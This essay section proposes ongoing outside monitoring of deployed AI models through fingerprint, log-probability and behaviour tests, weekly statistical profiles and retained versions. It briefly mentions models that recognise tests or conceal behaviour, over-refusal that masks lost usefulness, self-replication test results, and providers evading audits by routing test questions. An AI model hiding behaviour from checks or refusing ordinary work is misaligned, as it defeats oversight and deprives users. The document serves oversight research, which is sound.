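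### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

An early study shows how easily people confuse these questions. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same prompts to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One task was to say whether a number was prime, and in the paper's first draft all 500 numbers were prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June.

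*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a post on the blog AI Snake Oil (since renamed AI as Normal Technology), pointed out that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". Because the test contained only primes, this change in default guess looked like a large drop in accuracy. The post distinguishes a model's capability from its behaviour in response to a particular prompt, and found evidence only that the behaviour had changed.

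Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to the test, on which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in the earlier version to 51% in the June version. The June version labelled nearly every number composite. It also did not follow an instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four. Even the 84% is weak evidence that GPT-4 had an ability to lose. The compos
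 numbers were drawn at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about two-thirds of composites end in an even digit or a 5. A model that labelled those numbers composite and all others prime would also score about 84%.

The change in behaviour was real and could have broken software that relied on the model. The dispute also shows that a profile should include questions that a model can get wrong in either direction. A set of dangerous requests needs a matching set of harmless ones that look similar. Otherwise, a model that starts refusing everything will seem to have become safer, and the profile won't show that it has also become less useful.

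### Checking for a substituted model

Many customers reach a model through an API, a connection over which their software sends requests and receives answers. They can't see which model is at the other end. A company that sells access could save money by running a smaller model, or a compressed copy that stores the model's parameters less precisely. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a check that uses only the answers:

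1. The checker sends about 25 prompts to the API and to a trusted reference copy, and collects about ten answers to each prompt from both.
2. The checker compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token, meaning a word or part of a word.
3. The checker averages these counts and calculates: discrepancy = API pairs + reference pairs − 2 × mixed pairs.
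4. The checker shuffles the answers between the two sources many times and recalculates. If the real discrepancy is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the API fails.

If the three averages were 12, 11 and 9 matching positions, the discrepancy would be 5. If both sources ran the same model, mixed pairs would match about as often as the others and the discrepancy would be near zero.

In simulations, the test had a median detection rate of 77% across several kinds of compression and other alterations. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published models. Each audit cost less than $1. One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed, although the team says it did not share the work with any provider before publication.

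A newer and cheaper method, from *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), identifies a model by having it pick from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models tend to favour some options over others, so 50 answers to each of five such questions form a fingerprint. The researchers tested 16 current models in every combination of claimed and actual model. For the four models they studied most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time, and each audit cost less than five cents.

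Some resellers do seem to substitute a different model for the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined unofficial resellers whose services appear in 187 research papers. Of the 24 model services it checked, 11 failed a fingerprint test. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. A failed fingerprint test is strong evidence of substitution, but not proof, and a customer can't infer from a pass that the service will still provide the same model the following week.

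These studies of closed models use the developer's own API as the trusted reference, so they can catch a dishonest reseller but not a dishonest developer. An outside laboratory could check the developer by fingerprinting the model it tests before release and comparing that fingerprint with one taken from the released product. A mismatch would suggest that the developer had submitted one model for testing and sold another.

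The laboratory would have to match the settings carefully. Miao and colleagues found that even an instruction to answer in lower case made their test flag an unchanged DeepSeek model in at least 99 of 100 audits. Tests can also miss partial substitution. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that when a compressed model gave a fifth of the answers, the test by Gao and colleagues flagged the substitution no more often than chance. A provider could also recognise the test questions and send only those to the genuine model, a problem Miao and colleagues leave unsolved.

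Special hardware could settle which model a provider is running. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that can produce a signed record of the model file it ran. Cai and colleagues found that using one reduced a small model's total output under heavy load by less than 3%. But the provider has to agree to install the system, and the customer has to trust the chip maker.

### Watching for small changes

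A more sensitive method uses the probabilities behind the answers. Before choosing each token, a model assigns a probability to every possible token, and some APIs return the highest few. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply and recorded the logarithms of these probabilities. The values vary between identical requests, partly because servers process requests in different groups, so the researchers averaged them over many requests. They then shuffled the results between two sets of requests to test whether the sets' averages differed by more than chance.

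In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training. Checking hourly would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The researchers ran it on 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, but nobody could say how many were real. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

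Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, return these probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoid the need for them by searching for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely first token. With the randomness setting at its lowest, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it switches between the two. A tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, so one of the two tokens stops appearing.

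If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers to a prompt, three responses will agree by chance a quarter of the time, so one prompt is not enough to show that the model has changed. With five such prompts, the chance that all five produce three matching responses is about one in a thousand. The researchers followed 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public log confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

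| Method | What the checker needs | Cost | What a flag could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality test | Text answers and a trusted reference | Under $1 an audit | A different model, compression or different settings |
| Fingerprint from short choices | Text answers and a trusted reference | Under $0.05 an audit | A different model or different instructions |
| Probability tracking | An API that returns probabilities | About $0.14 a year for hourly checks | Any change to the model, instructions or hardware |
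| Tied prompts | Text answers at the lowest randomness | About $2 a year for hourly checks | Any change to the model, instructions or hardware |
| Trusted hardware | The provider's cooperation | Under 3% of output under heavy load | The processor ran a different model file |

Such monitoring could also help honest developers. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded some of Claude's answers for weeks before the company detected them. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to one model. But an alarm that responds to a new graphics chip as readily as to a new model cannot show whether the model is safe. A checker has to test the model's behaviour to assess safety.

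### Repeating tests of behaviour

The best-known example is the testing of successive models by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers more than 30 systems released up to October 2025, and the institute generally repeated each task ten times per model. The success rate on its tests of whether a model could copy itself to other computers rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. For one category of harmful request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to break through one model's safeguards as another's, though the two models were released only six months apart.

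These results show why findings about one version do not carry over to the next. The institute's charts mostly follow the best score to date from any company, so the results do not describe any one product. A line may rise because one developer overtook another, while every existing product stayed the same.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) comes closer to a profile because it compares older and newer models from the same families. It reports that the newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially fewer requests than their predecessors, which could mean weaker safeguards or fewer needless refusals. The study's scale also gave every refusal the least harmful rating, so a model could score well by declining to answer. A profile should therefore record refusals and harmful answers separately.

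The longest series that measures a fixed set of behaviours comes from a developer, OpenAI. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports rates of the same categories of misconduct in ChatGPT traffic from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The samples contained about 200,000 conversations for each of the three earlier models and 700,000 for the latest. Misconduct that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear only about twice in each smaller sample, so a doubling of its rate would be hard to distinguish from chance.

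Random variation can also look like a change. In a small manual test in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), database code written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed one check the next. The paper suggests that the provider had changed its infrastructure without announcing it, but a model can easily write slightly different code when asked twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* therefore recommends a "null test", which compares two samples from a model known not to have changed. The measured difference should be zero apart from noise.

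A model's behaviour can also change while its failure rate stays the same. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of stored requests on which two versions produce different outcomes, such as one answering and the other refusing. If a new version answered 15 requests in 1,000 that the old one refused, and refused 15 others that the old one answered, the overall refusal rate would not change, but this share would be 3%. A reviewer could then read the responses to those 30 requests. The measure does not detect a refusal that becomes ruder or an answer that becomes more dangerous, so somebody still has to grade the content.

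### What a weekly profile could detect

Suppose an outside checker sends a model 1,000 requests a week that it ought to refuse, drawn at random from a large secret collection. The model normally answers 2% of them. Weekly results will vary around that figure with a standard error of

√(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 1,000) = 0.44 percentage points

A week at 3.5% would be 3.4 standard errors above normal, which chance alone would produce about once in 750 weeks. This assumes the checker knows the normal rate of 2% precisely. If that rate came from a single earlier week of 1,000 requests, the rise would be only 2.4 standard errors, so the checker should begin with a baseline of perhaps 10,000 requests.

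A useful profile needs many such markers, covering different kinds of harm, false statements and misuse of tools. With 200 markers and a 99% range for each, about two markers a week will give a false alarm. Widening the range to 99.99% would cut that to about one a year, but it would raise the upper limit for the marker above from about 3.1% to 3.7%, so a week at 3.5% would no longer raise an alarm.

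The checker can do better by keeping the 99% range and repeating each flagged test with 10,000 new requests. The standard error then falls to 0.14 points, and a true rate of 3.5% would be more than ten standard errors above normal. Only about one false alarm in a hundred would be flagged again, or roughly one a year. If each marker has its own 1,000 requests, repeating the tests behind two false alarms adds about 10% to the week's testing. The initial test would flag a real rise to 3.5% in about 73% of weeks, so the checker would have about a 93% chance of noticing it within two weeks.

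These figures depend on consistent grading. If an AI system grades the answers and its developer updates it, every marker may shift at once. The checker should keep the grader fixed or have any new grader regrade a sample of old answers.

### Where models differ from athletes

The athlete biological passport works because the body changes slowly, its markers are hard to fake, officials track each sample, and researchers know roughly what clean blood looks like. AI products don't reliably meet any of these conditions.

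Developers replace models for good reasons, so a checker cannot keep a single profile going for ten years. Each version needs its own baseline, which a checker can collect in a day. The checker should compare later results with that baseline as well as with the previous week's results. If the failure rate rose by 0.3 points a week, each weekly change would look like noise, but after five weeks the rate would have gone from 2% to 3.5%.

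Behaviour also depends heavily on context. A short clarification eliminated the cheating in Ozer and Nti's programming tasks without any change to the models. In three incidents in 2025, somebody had altered the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. A checker should therefore test the product as customers receive it and, separately, the underlying model with fixed instructions. If only the product's results change, the likely cause is the system prompt or the surrounding software.

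No group of models is known to be free of hidden faults. A model's own baseline is also suspect, because the model may have been faulty when the baseline was set, like an athlete who was doping from the start. A profile can reveal a change for the worse but cannot show that the starting point was safe. Evidence of that has to come from the tests at release, despite their weaknesses.

Keeping markers secret is the hardest condition to meet. A developer sees every question that arrives through its API and could train the model on it, so a marker starts to lose its secrecy the first time a checker uses it. A profile would also fail to expose a model that recognises the tests. A flat profile is therefore reassuring about accidental changes, but much less so about deliberate concealment by the developer or the model.

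### Keeping old versions

AI has a large advantage over sport because a developer can keep an exact copy of every version of a model. Testers can put any number of new questions to a stored model, including ones nobody had thought of when it was in use, whereas a stored urine sample runs out and contains only what was in the athlete's body that day. Chen and colleagues could compare two versions of GPT-4 only because both were still available.

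Keeping old versions of a model helps to establish when a problem began. Suppose a new test finds a dangerous fault in the current model, and the developer has kept the previous 32 versions. If the fault persisted once it appeared, a checker could test the middle version, rule out about half of the remaining versions and repeat, finding the first faulty version in five or six rounds. The developer could then warn the customers who had used the affected versions.

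Keeping the old versions available also lets the checker change the questions used as secret markers without breaking the series. A new question starts with no history, but the checker can run it on all the old versions and fill in the history afterwards.

Storing a model costs little compared with training it. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. The developer would also have to keep the system prompt, settings, safety filters and software, because the parameters alone do not reproduce the product. It can't keep some things, such as the websites an agent visited. A thief could steal any additional copy, so the copies should stay in the developer's secure storage.

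The developer could give an outside body a cryptographic hash of each version at release, to prevent a later swap. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. It reveals nothing useful about the model, but it changes if the file is altered. A matching hash would prove only that the stored file is the one the developer registered, so the checker would still need trusted hardware or a fingerprint test to link that file to the product customers used.

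### A workable profile

A regulator could combine these methods at modest cost. On release, the developer would register the hash, the system prompt and the settings, and an outside checker would measure the model's baseline behaviour. The developer would declare every later change to the model or its instructions, however small, before introducing it. The checker would then test the old and new versions side by side.

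Between declared changes, the checker would run the cheap tests for substitution every day and the behaviour tests every week. It would send some of these tests through ordinary customer accounts, so that the developer could not easily give the checker special treatment. It would keep one set of questions fixed to compare results over time, and use a second, secret set, replacing perhaps a quarter of it each month.

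A flag would lead to the following steps:

1. The checker repeats the test with a larger, fresh sample.
2. If the result holds, the checker runs the same questions on the retained version to see whether the product has really changed.
3. The developer has a fixed time, such as two weeks, to explain the change and supply the relevant records.
4. If the explanation is inadequate, an auditor inspects the developer's logs and the model itself.

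None of these steps is a penalty. Chauvin and colleagues likewise present log-probability tracking as a trigger for deeper investigation. A flag may come from new hardware, a faulty grader or an improvement. Whether a confirmed change is a breach depends on what the developer had promised. Any change would break a promise not to modify the model, but a promise that it will keep refusing certain requests is broken only if it starts to answer them.

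Anyone relying on an earlier audit needs to know that it may be out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors should state the assumptions behind their findings, and that the findings should lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. A confirmed flag could suspend the affected finding until someone repeats the work.

The developer would face a sanction for conduct an investigator could prove, such as making an undeclared change or destroying a retained version. These are breaches of procedure, so an authority could punish them without proving that the model had become dangerous.
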